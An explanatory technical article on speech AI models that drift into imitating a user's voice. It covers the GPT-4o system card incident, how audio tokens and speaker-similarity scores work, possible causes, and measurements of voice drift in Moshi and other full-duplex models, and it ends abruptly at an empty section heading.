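# Unintended voice imitation by speech models, and the classifiers that keep them to preset voices

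## What is unintended voice imitation?

Unintended voice imitation is a fault in speech models, the AI systems that take in a user's speech and answer aloud. In rare reported cases, a model's output shifts from the voice its developer assigned to one resembling the user's, though nobody asked for an imitation. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report published on 8 August 2024 about the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. In a recording in the report, GPT-4o is talking with a red teamer, a tester who looks for faults on the developer's behalf, when it shouts "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's.

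Between early March and late June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried successive versions of OpenAI's model, at first in single exchanges and by the end in real-time conversations through the iPhone app. OpenAI reported "rare instances" in which the output emulated the user's voice, and discussed them under non-adversarial situations, where nobody is trying to misuse the model. It gave no figure from which outsiders could work out a rate. The clip's caption describes the voices as similar-sounding but gives no measurement, so listeners have to judge the likeness by ear. OpenAI still considered the behaviour a remaining weakness of the model, and it runs a classifier meant to end the conversation when the voice is wrong.

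In a footnote, OpenAI reports that it "correlated some instances" of the behaviour with short, often inaudible voice messages, which users tend to produce in loud surroundings (such as when driving with the phone in hands-free mode) or when they need to cough. Many retellings go further and say that background noise triggered the imitation, but OpenAI reports only a correlation and does not say that the "No!" clip is among those instances.

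The press accounts differ in how far they go beyond this. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* states as fact that a noisy input triggered the mimicry. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*, suggests that noise may lead the model to treat the user's voice as relevant to the conversation, and compares this to prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats material slipped into its input as an instruction. heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* is more careful. It notes that OpenAI gives no reason for the case shown, and it reports the noise theory as a suspicion of the technology site Ars Technica. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* retells the incident without giving a cause. The noise explanation for this clip is therefore a conjecture by journalists, which is reasonable given the footnote but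 which OpenAI has not confirmed for this case.

### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

Unintended voice imitation was hardly possible in older voice assistants. These are cascaded systems, made of separate programs that run in sequence: a speech recognizer transcribes what the user said, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the speech model of that name from the laboratory Kyutai, describes the drawbacks of this design. Delays add up to several seconds, and the text model never receives information that a transcript cannot hold, such as emotion, accent, and sounds in the room.

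That loss also helps prevent voice imitation. The transcript leaves out the user's voice, so the synthesizer may mispronounce a name or produce a glitch, but it has no sample of the user to copy. Someone could remove this protection by deliberately building a cascade that gives the synthesizer a recording of the user. This follows from the design of such systems and is not a measured result.

An end-to-end speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. OpenAI says that a single neural network processes all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, whether text, sound or image. This design makes responses much faster. GPT-4o answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, and Défossez and colleagues report about 200 milliseconds for Moshi. Moshi is also full-duplex, which means it listens and speaks at the same time, without dividing the conversation into turns. It processes the user's audio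 and its own as two parallel streams, and it always produces something on its own stream, even if only silence.

The important difference for voice imitation is the context, the past material from which a model computes its next output. Moshi's context covers 3,000 steps, or about four minutes, and it holds the user's speech from that time as sound, including timbre and accent as well as words. At each step, according to *RetroThinker* (2026), a large network reads the user's audio together with the model's own audio and running transcript, and predicts the next piece of text; a smaller network then uses the result to produce the next short segment of speech. The user's voice is therefore an input to every segment of the reply, which makes imitation possible but does not by itself make it likely.

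### Audio tokens

Language models predict one item after another from a fixed vocabulary, which a sound wave does not have. A neural audio codec supplies one by cutting the wave into short frames and replacing each frame with a few discrete codes, called audio tokens. The speech model works only with these tokens, and the codec can turn a sequence of them back into sound.

The codec in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), for example, produces 12.5 frames a second, each representing 80 milliseconds of sound, and describes each frame with 16 codes, which makes 200 codes a second. Each code is one of 2,048 entries in a table called a codebook, so it carries 11 bits, and a second of speech is compressed to 2,200 bits. At this rate, a ten-second question from a user enters the context as 2,000 codes.

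Mimi, the codec that Moshi uses, has the same frame rate with eight codes per frame. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), which adapts Moshi to Japanese, explains that training pushes the first code of each frame to hold what the speech means, while the other seven hold how it sounds. Qwen Team's codec has a similar split, with one code for content and 15 for acoustic detail. The first of the 15 gives a rough description, and each later code encodes the error that remains.

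The details above come from models whose makers published them. We can only infer that GPT-4o uses codes of this kind. The inference is consistent with OpenAI's description of the model as autoregressive, meaning that each piece of its output depends on the pieces before it.

### Speaker embeddings and similarity

To say that an output "resembles the user" with any precision takes a measure of likeness between voices. The usual one starts from a speaker embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that a separate neural network computes from a stretch of speech. Training arranges these vectors so that clips of the same person point in nearly the same direction, whatever the person is saying. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

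$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

A single clip is a shaky guide to a voice, since the words, the mood and the microphone all leave traces in the vector. Researchers therefore combine several clips into one reference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, do it as follows. They take the model's speech from the first minute of a conversation, cut it into three-second pieces (keeping a leftover piece only if it lasts at least two seconds), compute an embedding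 $\mathbf{z}_j$ for each piece and scale it to length 1. Then they add the vectors up and scale the sum back to length 1:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\sum_j \mathbf{z}_j}{\bigl\lVert\sum_j \mathbf{z}_j\bigr\rVert}$$

The first scaling gives every piece equal weight in determining the result's direction, and the second makes the reference directly comparable with any new clip.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose two clips of a preset voice, one of the fixed voices a developer has approved, have the embeddings (0.96, 0.28) and (0.80, 0.60). Their sum is (1.76, 0.88), which has length 1.97, so the reference for the preset is (0.89, 0.45). Let the user's reference be (−0.28, 0.96). The similarity between preset and user is then 0.18, which makes them clearly different voices. Now the model produces three clips:

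| Output clip | Embedding | Similarity to preset | Similarity to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.89 | −0.28 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.18 | −0.94 |

Clip A is in the assigned voice. Clip B has left it and sounds like the user. Clip C has left it too, and whoever it sounds like, it isn't the user. (Scores as extreme as −0.94 come easily in two dimensions. Real embeddings have many more, and unrelated speakers tend to land nearer to zero.)

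Kim and colleagues ran 90 simulated ten-minute conversations with each of four full-duplex models and scored the voice in each later minute against the voice in the first. In the second minute, when the voice had had little time to change, the average scores were between 0.68 and 0.82. So a score well below 1 is normal even for a voice that hasn't changed, at least with clips this short. Speaker verification, the task of deciding whether a clip comes from one claimed speaker, means choosing a threshold below such values and accepting any clip that scores above it.

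The same kind of score can measure how well a speaker's identity survives conversion into a codec's codes. Qwen Team passed 2,620 recorded utterances through their codec and back and compared each speaker before and after. The average similarity was 0.95. Six other codecs, including a 16-code version of Mimi, scored 0.82 to 0.87. Qwen Team was testing its own product against rivals. It also used a different embedding network than Kim and colleagues did, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that audio tokens preserve a good deal of a speaker's identity, so a model with the user's tokens in its context has a usable description of the user's voice.

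### Where a voice can go

Voice drift is any departure from the assigned voice, whether sudden, as in the GPT-4o clip, or gradual, over several minutes. Imitation of the user is one form. Two other outcomes are easily confused with imitation but have quite different consequences.

The model may switch to another voice from its training. This could be a second preset (heise counted four in ChatGPT at the time) or one of the many people recorded in the training data. OpenAI evidently takes the possibility seriously, since it included clips of its other preset voices when it tested its classifier. A switch between presets is confusing, but the voice actors for both have cooperated with the company. A switch to someone in the training data would be more serious for that person, who may not have agreed to have their voice imitated.

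A model's output may also stop sounding like any speaker. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, some speech degenerated into noise. Just after the nine-minute mark of one conversation, the internal text of a model named Raon-SpeechChat read "Let me know when Alright", but a speech recognizer transcribed its audio as only "Shyash sh". In the final minute of that model's conversations, the average similarity to its opening voice was 0.23, although only 12 of the 90 conversations still contained enough speech to score. The embedding network computes a vector for any audio, even a hiss, so a vector for such noise doesn't identify a speaker.

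Strictly, a speech model is imitating only if its output moves towards the voice of a speaker it has heard in the conversation. That speaker is usually the user, but could also be a passenger in the car or someone on a television in the room.

A low similarity to the assigned voice is not enough to tell these outcomes apart. Kim and colleagues measured distance from the model's own first minute, so their falling scores are evidence of drift but don't show what the voice drifted toward. Establishing imitation also requires comparing the output with a reference built from the user's speech, and accounting for how similar the user and the preset were to begin with. If a user already scores 0.60 against the preset, an output that scores 0.65 against that user proves very little. The evidence needed is a rise in similarity to the user together with a fall in similarity to the preset.

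### Deliberate cloning

Copying a voice from a short sample is also a product feature. Qwen Team advertise a text-to-speech system that clones a speaker's voice from three seconds of audio. The system can either condense the sample into a speaker embedding and condition the new speech on it, or place the recording and its transcript in the model's context so that the model continues in the same voice. According to Qwen Team, the second method better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

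The second route resembles an ordinary conversation with an end-to-end model, in which the context also contains a recording of a person and the model also has to speak next. The technical ability may well be the same in both cases. Cloning differs from unintended imitation in that somebody supplies a sample and asks for the voice. OpenAI itself relies on this ability to give GPT-4o a preset voice, by placing a sample of that voice in the system message, the hidden text and audio that open every conversation.

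### The harms

The most immediate objection is about consent. People who talk to an assistant agree to have their words processed, but not to hear their own voice say things they never said. Tangermann called the GPT-4o clip "a wild breach of consent". The objection holds even if nobody else is listening and the words are harmless.

Confusion about who is speaking matters more when other people are listening. On a speakerphone or in a recording, they will take a sentence in the user's voice for something the user said. This concern is based on how people use voice assistants, not on any reported incident. For example, passengers would hear the reply during the hands-free driving that OpenAI mentions in its footnote.

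Impersonation is the most serious harm and the one least tied to accidents. OpenAI names fraud and the spread of false information as risks, and gives the example of a user who uploads a clip of someone and asks GPT-4o to speak in that person's voice. An accidental imitation defrauds nobody if only the imitated person hears it. But accidental and deliberate imitation rely on the same ability. If users found a dependable way to trigger accidental imitation, they could play the model recordings of other people and use it as a voice-cloning tool, which the developer never meant to release. OpenAI judged the remaining risk of unauthorized voices "minimal", based on its preset voices, its classifier and its own internal tests of the two.

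## Why can a model with an assigned voice speak in another?

A speech model learns to continue in whatever voice the preceding audio contains. This keeps its assigned voice steady through most conversations, but the model can also switch to the user's voice because the preceding audio includes the user's speech.

### Continuing a recording means continuing its speaker

Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe the simplest kind of speech model. Developers typically train it on unlabelled recordings, and its only task is to predict the next audio token. If a recording consists of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the model gives it the probability

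$$p(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

and training raises this probability for the recordings in the collection.

Nothing in the formula mentions speakers. But in most recordings the person talking now is the person who was talking a tenth of a second ago, so tokens that continue the same timbre are the better guess. A model that missed this would lose some accuracy on every frame. Training therefore pushes it to pick up the speaker from the past audio and keep going in that voice. One can describe what a good predictor has to approximate by treating the voice as a hidden variable $s$:

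$$p(a_t\mid a_{<t})=\sum_s p(s\mid a_{<t})\;p(a_t\mid s,a_{<t})$$

The first factor is how strongly the audio so far points to voice $s$, and the second is what that voice would probably produce next. (The network need not compute this sum explicitly.)

A few seconds of speech can settle the first factor. Suppose, for illustration, that each 80-millisecond frame is 1.2 times as probable if the true speaker produced it as if another speaker did. After three seconds, or 37 frames, the odds in favour of the true speaker have grown by a factor of $1.2^{37}$, about 850, and after ten seconds by a factor of several billion. Real evidence accumulates more slowly because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but it still accumulates quickly.

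The model predicts each frame of audio from the earlier ones, including those it produced itself, so it tends to continue in the voice it has been using. The same should be true of a wrong voice, since a few frames that sound like the user make more of them likely. This may be why GPT-4o, in OpenAI's clip, kept speaking in the tester's voice after the "No!"

In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of feedback for words in Moshi and PersonaPlex, an Nvidia model with the same basic architecture. They inserted the word "purple" into a conversation where it had not occurred and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. The model used the word more often when they had inserted it more times, and this effect was strongest in PersonaPlex. A matching experiment for voices would insert one second of another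 person's speech into the model's own output.

The first demonstrations that a model imitates a speaker's voice when it continues a recording came from models that held no conversations. As Défossez and colleagues recount, a system from 2021 could generate short sentences in a single speaker's voice. AudioLM, which Google researchers presented in 2022, first predicts tokens for the content and then predicts acoustic tokens. With the acoustic tokens, it could produce coherent continuations lasting dozens of seconds, in arbitrary voices and recording conditions. In a typical demonstration, the researchers gave it three seconds of speech from a person absent from its training data, and it continued with new words in that person's voice. AudioLM had no transcript and no component for cloning voices.

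In January 2023, Microsoft's VALL-E used the effect for text-to-speech. Microsoft trained it on about 60,000 hours of English speech. To copy a voice, it takes a three-second recording of the speaker and the text to read, then predicts the codec tokens that should follow. In Arora and colleagues' terms, VALL-E models speech given text, whereas AudioLM models speech alone.

Both results are old for this field, but they are good evidence that a model needs no special training to imitate a voice in its context. They concern only one speaker at a time. A conversation adds a second speaker, so the model must also determine which voice to continue.

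### The preset voice is also a sample

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o learns to use an assigned voice during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a general model into an assistant. In all of the audio data for this stage, the ideal answers use "the voice sample in the system message as the base voice". Each training example therefore pairs a voice sample, called a voice prompt, with an answer in the same voice, and training rewards the model for taking its voice from the system message.

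The model therefore uses the same ability to speak in its assigned voice as it does to clone one, but it is less clear how much its weights also encode the preset voices. Post-training repeatedly used a small set of approved voices, and GPT-4o may have learned them well enough that the sample serves mainly to select one. A preset voice would then have an advantage over a user's voice, which the model gets only from the conversation. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this.

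The context of a conversation contains the voice prompt $v$, the user's audio $u$ up to the present moment, and the model's own earlier output $a_{<t}$. Applied to this case, the sum over voices becomes

$$p(a_t\mid v,u,a_{<t})=w_{\text{preset}}\,p_{\text{preset}}(a_t)+w_{\text{user}}\,p_{\text{user}}(a_t)+w_{\text{other}}\,p_{\text{other}}(a_t)$$

Each $p$ on the right is the distribution of the next token if that voice were speaking. The three weights add up to 1, and they depend on everything in the context. In a normal conversation $w_{\text{preset}}$ is close to 1. Imitation requires $w_{\text{user}}$ to become large at some point, and there are two ways for that to happen:

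$$w_{\text{user}}=P(U)\,P(\text{user's voice}\mid U)+P(M)\,P(\text{user's voice}\mid M)$$

Here $U$ means that the next tokens continue the user's speech, and $M$ means that they belong to the model's own reply. The first term covers the case where the model keeps speaking as the user when it should be replying. The second covers the case where it does reply but takes the voice from the wrong sample.

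Invented numbers show how much depends on the turn. Let the model put 99.9% on its own turn at the start of a reply. Let it use the user's voice in 95% of cases when it continues the user's speech, and in only 0.01% when it speaks for itself. Then

$$w_{\text{user}}=0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.0001\approx0.001$$

and nine tenths of this comes from the mistaken turn. If a cough lowers the figure for its own turn from 99.9% to 90%, $w_{\text{user}}$ rises to about 0.095, roughly ninety times as much, although the model has become no worse at matching voices to speakers.

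A mistaken turn should produce words the user might have said next, while a mistaken sample should produce the assistant's answer in the user's voice. A sudden "No!" in the middle of the assistant's speech sounds more like an interruption by the user, which fits a mistaken turn slightly better, but one clip isn't enough to decide between them. OpenAI's tests of its classifier included clips in which GPT-4o had used "a voice from the prompt" in its output, a description that fits both errors.

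Chance also plays a part, because speech models usually draw their tokens at random from the predicted distribution. Kim and colleagues list the settings for the released versions of Moshi and PersonaPlex. Each audio code is drawn from the 250 most likely entries of a codebook at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely codes somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do. With eight codes a frame, ten minutes of output takes 60,000 draws, and some will by chance fit the user's voice better than the preset. A single code changes very little, and the next draws will mostly return to the preset. A real switch needs several frames that fit the user's voice better, until the model's own output starts to count as evidence for that voice. This would make imitation rare and hard to reproduce, as OpenAI reports, though other explanations would also be consistent with that.

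### What could set it off

OpenAI's system card gives no cause for the imitations, and the company does not appear to have published a causal analysis since. The possible explanations below vary considerably in how much evidence supports them.

The simplest explanation is that the model misidentifies whose turn it is. People in natural conversation overlap for 10 to 20% of their speaking time, according to a figure cited by Défossez and colleagues, and they often pause mid-sentence. If a model marks the end of the user's turn too early, or misses it, the latest speech in the context is an unfinished sentence in the user's voice. The natural continuation is the rest of that sentence in the same voice, which is what AudioLM would produce. This explanation is plausible and requires nothing unusual of the model, but no published experiment seems to have moved or removed the turn boundaries and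 then measured which voice the model uses.

Noise and interruptions could cause the same confusion about whose turn it is. The evidence is the correlation in OpenAI's footnote between some of the imitations and short, often inaudible voice messages. A cough or half a second of road noise gives the model hardly anything to answer, so the context is a weaker guide to who should speak next. Such a message also contains very little of the user's voice, so if GPT-4o imitated the user just after one, it must have drawn on earlier turns for the likeness. This makes it more likely that the model mistook whose turn it was than that a fresh sample of the user's voice overpowered the preset.

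OpenAI's tests may have been poorly suited to finding this trigger. For many evaluations, OpenAI used a synthesizer to turn written prompts into speech. It warns that such inputs may not capture background noise or cross-talk, which could change the model's behaviour in practical use. But the red teamers spoke to the model themselves, and they are OpenAI's most likely source for the real cases.

Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on interruptions. In their main experiment, the simulated user always waited for the model to finish, yet the voices of several models drifted. Their findings largely held when GPT-Live-1, a commercial full-duplex model that does interrupt and murmur assent, played the user. Gradual voice drift can therefore happen without interruptions. The sudden imitation in OpenAI's clip may still require one, since these experiments didn't compare the output with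 the user's voice.

#### Long conversations

Researchers have studied long conversations more than any other possible cause, and these could weaken the preset in two ways. Moshi and PersonaPlex each have a four-minute context that works as a sliding window, dropping the oldest frame whenever a new one arrives. If nothing protects the voice prompt, it is gone after about four minutes, and the model can then copy the assigned voice only from its own recent speech, which is already a copy. In models that keep the whole conversation, the voice prompt stays in the context but shrinks as a share of it. A ten-second prompt makes up 4% of a four-minute context and less than 2% of a ten-minute one.

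The simulations by Kim and colleagues fit the first possibility. PersonaPlex starts with a voice prompt, and its voice's similarity to its own first minute fell from 0.70 in the fourth minute to 0.33 in the eighth. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which also starts from a reference recording but keeps its whole context, stayed near 0.75 for most of the ten minutes. Its result is also evidence that a growing context doesn't have to overwhelm the voice sample. A model can learn to give a few positions a great deal of weight, however many others there are.

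The comparison is at most suggestive, because the two models differ in many ways besides memory. Raon-SpeechChat also keeps its whole context, and its voice still broke down at the end, though Kim and colleagues ran it without a voice prompt. So a model's voice can break down even when the model drops nothing from its context.

A rival explanation for PersonaPlex is that the sliding window discards the model's first stored entry along with the voice prompt. Each entry holds intermediate results from a past frame, which the model uses to process later frames. The first entry is special because the model computes it with nothing before it. Moshi's public fine-tuning code starts every training chunk with such an entry, but in a long conversation the window eventually discards it. Kim, Godiva and colleagues suspected that this mismatch makes the models collapse.

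To test this, they played 40 recorded human conversations to each of the two models, for up to an hour. Every run ended in gibberish. When they varied the length of the window, the gibberish began after about 2.7 window lengths. With silence as input it still began after about 2.5, so the content of the conversation can't be the main cause. They also tried keeping one early entry in memory permanently. No run produced gibberish when that was the first entry, but at least one run did with every other single entry they tried.

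One entry covers 80 milliseconds, which is hardly enough to restore a lost voice sample. The start of the context therefore matters to these models for a reason that has little to do with voice, and PersonaPlex's falling similarity could be a symptom of the general collapse. The timing gives some support to the other explanation, the loss of the voice prompt. The similarity fell faster from the fifth minute, just after the window had filled, while 2.7 window lengths is nearly eleven minutes. But the quality of PersonaPlex's answers declined over the same minutes as its voice. Kim, Godiva and colleagues measured repetition, silence and gibberish, which don't show whether the voice changed. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping only the first entry in one condition and the whole voice prompt in another, and measuring speaker similarity in both.

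A long context is thus a tested cause of collapse and is associated with voice drift in at least some models. No one has tested whether it makes a model more likely to imitate the user. In the formula, losing the voice prompt lowers $w_{\text{preset}}$, but the weight could go to the user's voice, another voice, or no recognizable voice.

#### Imperfect training recordings

A model may also learn to switch voices from its training data. Moshi's makers needed recordings with each speaker on a separate track to teach it to keep two speakers apart, but most recordings mix everyone together. For one of Moshi's four training phases, they therefore simulated separate tracks using diarization, in which software marks who is speaking when. They then fine-tuned the model on a corpus of telephone conversations and on synthetic dialogues.

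Diarization software can mistakenly put a second of one caller's speech on the other caller's track. The voice on that track then changes to the other caller's and back, and the training objective rewards the model for predicting the switch. These errors are most likely where people overlap or interrupt each other, so the model could learn to switch voices in those situations. This is a reasonable suspicion about any model trained on such data, but the effect has not been measured. A developer could test it by deliberately adding labelling errors and counting the switches.

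*Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (Deja, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) describes a related fault in text-to-speech systems, called speaker leakage. A synthesizer trained on many speakers may take on characteristics that are over-represented in similar training utterances instead of those of the speaker it should use. The fault may affect only part of an utterance. These synthesizers received no user audio, so speaker leakage helps explain drift towards a third voice, the $w_{\text{other}}$ of the formula, but not imitation of the user.

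### How the design changes the risk

How easily a model makes these errors should depend on how it keeps the two speakers apart. Nobody appears to have run the same imitation test on the main designs, so this comparison is based on how the designs work.

Some models put both speakers into a single stream of tokens, one turn after another. Défossez and colleagues give SpeechGPT, Spectron and PSLM as examples, and note that the design depends on properly segmented turns. Just before a reply, the most recent audio in the stream is the user's. A model trained on plain recordings tends to continue in the same voice, and only the turn boundary and its later training as an assistant make it likely to change voice. A mistaken turn is therefore most dangerous in this design. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o's single network arranges the two speakers' audio, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o works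 this way.

Moshi's two parallel streams remove much of this ambiguity. The user's codes always arrive in one set of positions and Moshi's own in another, so the model doesn't have to infer who said what from the sound or from a boundary. But the same network processes both streams and models the user's tokens as well as Moshi's own, so it has learned a good deal about how the user's voice would continue. It could still put that continuation into the wrong stream, an error that faulty diarization would teach.

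Two-stream models also differ in where their assigned voice comes from. Kim and colleagues tested Moshi without a voice prompt, so its voice must come from training, while PersonaPlex takes its voice from a sample. An older two-stream model, dGSLM, passed on only content tokens, without acoustic detail. Such a model has little of the user's timbre to copy, but it also loses the tone of voice and background sounds that make end-to-end models attractive.

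*Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) describes how Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, uses two networks to produce speech. A language model called the Thinker writes the text of the answer, and a smaller model, the Talker, receives this text along with the Thinker's hidden states, the vectors it computes to produce its output. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, the Talker predicts the first of 16 codes, another module predicts the other 15, and a decoder turns all 16 into sound. The user selects a preset voice, such as Ethan or Chelsie, by an identifier, so no sample of the assigned voice competes with the user's speech.

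This design is closer to a cascaded system than Moshi is, and it should likewise be safer because the part that speaks has no direct recording of the user to continue. But hidden states can carry much more information than a transcript. In Chen's experiments, one fine-tuned version of the model changed its English voice after spoken questions but not after typed ones. It drifted towards another voice from the fine-tuning data, not the asker's, and the original model kept its voice. Still, the result suggests that something about a spoken question can reach the Talker and affect the voice of the answer.

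### How much of the speaker survives inside the model

The safety of a separate speech decoder depends partly on how much of the user's identity remains in the hidden states. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) studied this in systems that process speech in several stages. Using data on demographic traits and emotion, they trained a classifier to recover facts about the speaker from the representations at different stages, and they tried to mask selected attributes. Both the amount of leakage and the success of the masking depended on the stage and the attribute. A developer therefore can't assume that the speaker's identity is gone before the signal reaches the speech decoder, or that masking a speaker's age will also mask the voice.

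Evidence from model outputs is consistent with this. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested whether audio language models could infer eight private attributes from a person's voice without special training for the task. The models beat random guessing by 46.4%. GPT-4o evidently retains such information too, since OpenAI trained it to answer questions about a speaker's accent with a hedged guess, which requires more than the words. The company also trained it to refuse to identify people by their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. Such training changes what the model will answer, but may not remove the information about the voice.

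These findings are about privacy and apply only partly to imitation. Guessing that a speaker is British takes far less detail than reproducing that person's timbre. A classifier may also find information in a hidden state that the speech decoder never uses. To show that a design like Qwen3-Omni's can imitate its user, researchers would have to ask the same question in different voices, changing nothing else, and check whether the voice of the answer shifts in the same direction.

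## How often does the voice change, and towards whom?

Telling imitation from other voice drift requires comparing a model's output with the user's voice, and almost no published test does this. Défossez and colleagues made that comparison for Moshi in short conversations. Later studies followed other models for longer or after retraining, but compared their output only with the model's own earlier speech, a voice sample or speakers from the training data.

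### Moshi and its conversation partner

The safety section of the Moshi paper names imitation as a risk: the model should use its target voice and not mimic the user's. To test this, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They computed a speaker embedding for each segment of speech with WavLM, a speaker verification network. Moshi's first segment in a conversation served as the reference for its own voice, $\mathbf{m}$, and its partner's first segment as the reference for the partner's voice, $\mathbf{u}$. A later segment of Moshi's speech, $\mathbf{x}$, counts as closer to the partner if

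$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})>\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{m})$$

They left out segments that started in the first 15 seconds, so as not to count Moshi's first turn, which supplies the reference.

Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and to its partner's in 133 (1.3%). No other developer appears to have published a rate of this kind for a model in conversation.

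If all 133 segments were real imitations, the true rate would be 1.3%, and about 23% of conversations with 20 such segments would contain at least one imitation, assuming imitations occurred independently of each other. Real imitations would probably cluster, which would lower that share. It therefore matters what these segments are, but the test can't show that.

The rule allows only two answers, so it would label clip C of the earlier invented example as the preset, even though the clip sounded like neither speaker. A switch to a third voice can therefore pass as correct, and so can a voice that has moved towards the partner but is still slightly closer to its own reference. A garbled segment, meanwhile, counts as imitation if its embedding happens to be slightly closer to the partner's.

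Some of the synthetic partners may also have sounded like Moshi to begin with. If three in ten were similar enough for WavLM to misclassify one correct segment in 25, this would produce a rate of 1.2% without any imitation.

Repeating the comparison with a partner from a different conversation, whom Moshi had never heard, would separate the two cases. If 1.3% of the segments were still closer to this stranger's voice, the original count would be measurement error, and only an excess over the stranger's rate would be evidence of imitation. Listening to the 133 segments would also help and would take less than a day, but Défossez and colleagues don't report doing either check.

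#### The first 45 seconds

Défossez and colleagues also grouped the segments by start time to check whether the voice drifted during the conversation. Of the segments that started between 20 and 25 seconds in, 98.4% were closer to Moshi's own reference. In the next four five-second groups, the share was between 99.1% and 99.3%. They conclude that the voice does not drift.

This conclusion holds for a span of 25 seconds. The five groups contain 10,051 segments, or 97% of all those scored if, as the description suggests, they come from the same set. The test therefore provides very little evidence about longer conversations, although Moshi can keep four minutes of audio in its context.

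The few remaining segments look worse. The group percentages imply that about 97 of the 133 wrong-side segments started between 20 and 45 seconds, which leaves about 36 among the other 331 segments, or roughly 11%. The paper doesn't give start times for these segments, so they could come from just before the 20-second mark or from late in a conversation. If they came late, they would contradict the finding of no drift. The numbers are small and the inference is indirect, but a breakdown of the 331 segments by start time would be useful.

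The partner was also a synthetic speaker, whose speech was probably cleaner than that of a person in a car. The description of the test doesn't suggest that it included coughs, road noise or near-silent messages, which OpenAI correlated with some of GPT-4o's imitations. The 1.3% is at best an estimate for orderly conversations, and the rate with noisy or near-silent input could be quite different.

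### Ten-minute conversations

Kim and colleagues followed four full-duplex models for much longer. They ran 90 conversations with each model, three for every combination of three user personas and ten everyday topics, such as home cooking or a nearby day trip. A language model wrote the user's lines in response to a transcript of what the speech model had said, and a synthesizer read them aloud. The similarity average includes a minute only if the model produced at least five seconds of usable speech in it and the opening minute supplied at least ten seconds for the reference.

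The table gives the average similarity to the first minute, with the word error rate in brackets. This rate measures how much a speech recognizer's transcript of the audio differs from the model's own internal text. A high rate usually means the speech has become hard to understand or no longer matches the text.

| Model | 2nd minute | 5th minute | 8th minute | Last minute with a score | Conversations scored in that minute |
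|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 (2.8%) | 0.762 (10.1%) | 0.764 (11.0%) | 10th: 0.734 (15.5%) | 27 |
| Moshi | 0.682 (1.9%) | 0.643 (1.8%) | 0.590 (1.8%) | 9th: 0.560 (6.4%) | 11 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 (5.2%) | 0.636 (9.4%) | 0.327 (24.3%) | 10th: 0.284 (97.9%) | 49 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 (11.6%) | 0.804 (10.3%) | 0.688 (16.4%) | 10th: 0.234 (98.7%) | 12 |

Moshi provides the clearest evidence of a voice that changes while the speech stays intelligible. Between minutes 2 and 8, its similarity fell by about 0.015 a minute, while its word error rate never rose above 2.3%. This is consistent with the earlier test, because at that pace similarity would fall by less than 0.01 between seconds 20 and 45, and a test that only determines which of two speakers is closer would hardly detect that.

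Some of Moshi's decline may come from conversations dropping out of the average. The simulator ended a conversation after Moshi failed to answer three times in a row, and 84% had ended this way by the end of the ninth minute. The number with enough speech to score fell from 67 in the second minute to 43 in the eighth and 11 in the ninth. If the conversations that dropped out differed in voice from those that continued, the average would change even if Moshi's voice stayed the same within each conversation. Following the same 43 conversations from start to finish would remove this problem.

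PersonaPlex's voice changed far more than Moshi's. Between the fourth and eighth minutes, its similarity fell by about 0.09 a minute, six times as fast as Moshi's. In the eighth minute, the speech recognizer still got about three quarters of the words right. Most of the loss in similarity therefore came well before the tenth minute, when the speech broke down almost completely and the word error rate reached 97.9%.

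That is good evidence that something about the voice changed, but not that another speaker's voice replaced it. Kim and colleagues note that PersonaPlex's articulation and pronunciation deteriorate, and slurred speech in the original voice could also score low. The average rose to 0.370 in the ninth minute before falling again, but the number of scored conversations dropped from 78 to 67 at the same time, so the rise may reflect which conversations remained rather than a recovery.

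In Raon-SpeechChat, voice similarity and word accuracy declined at nearly the same time. Similarity was still 0.794 in the sixth minute but fell to 0.569 in the ninth, when the word error rate was 53.6%. A near-total breakdown followed in the tenth minute.

MiniCPM-o 4.5 kept its voice best, losing 0.041 in eight minutes. Its main fault was that it stopped answering, and two thirds of its conversations ended early. Its rising word error rate is less alarming than it looks, because its internal text increasingly ran ahead of its speech.

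#### What the scores leave out

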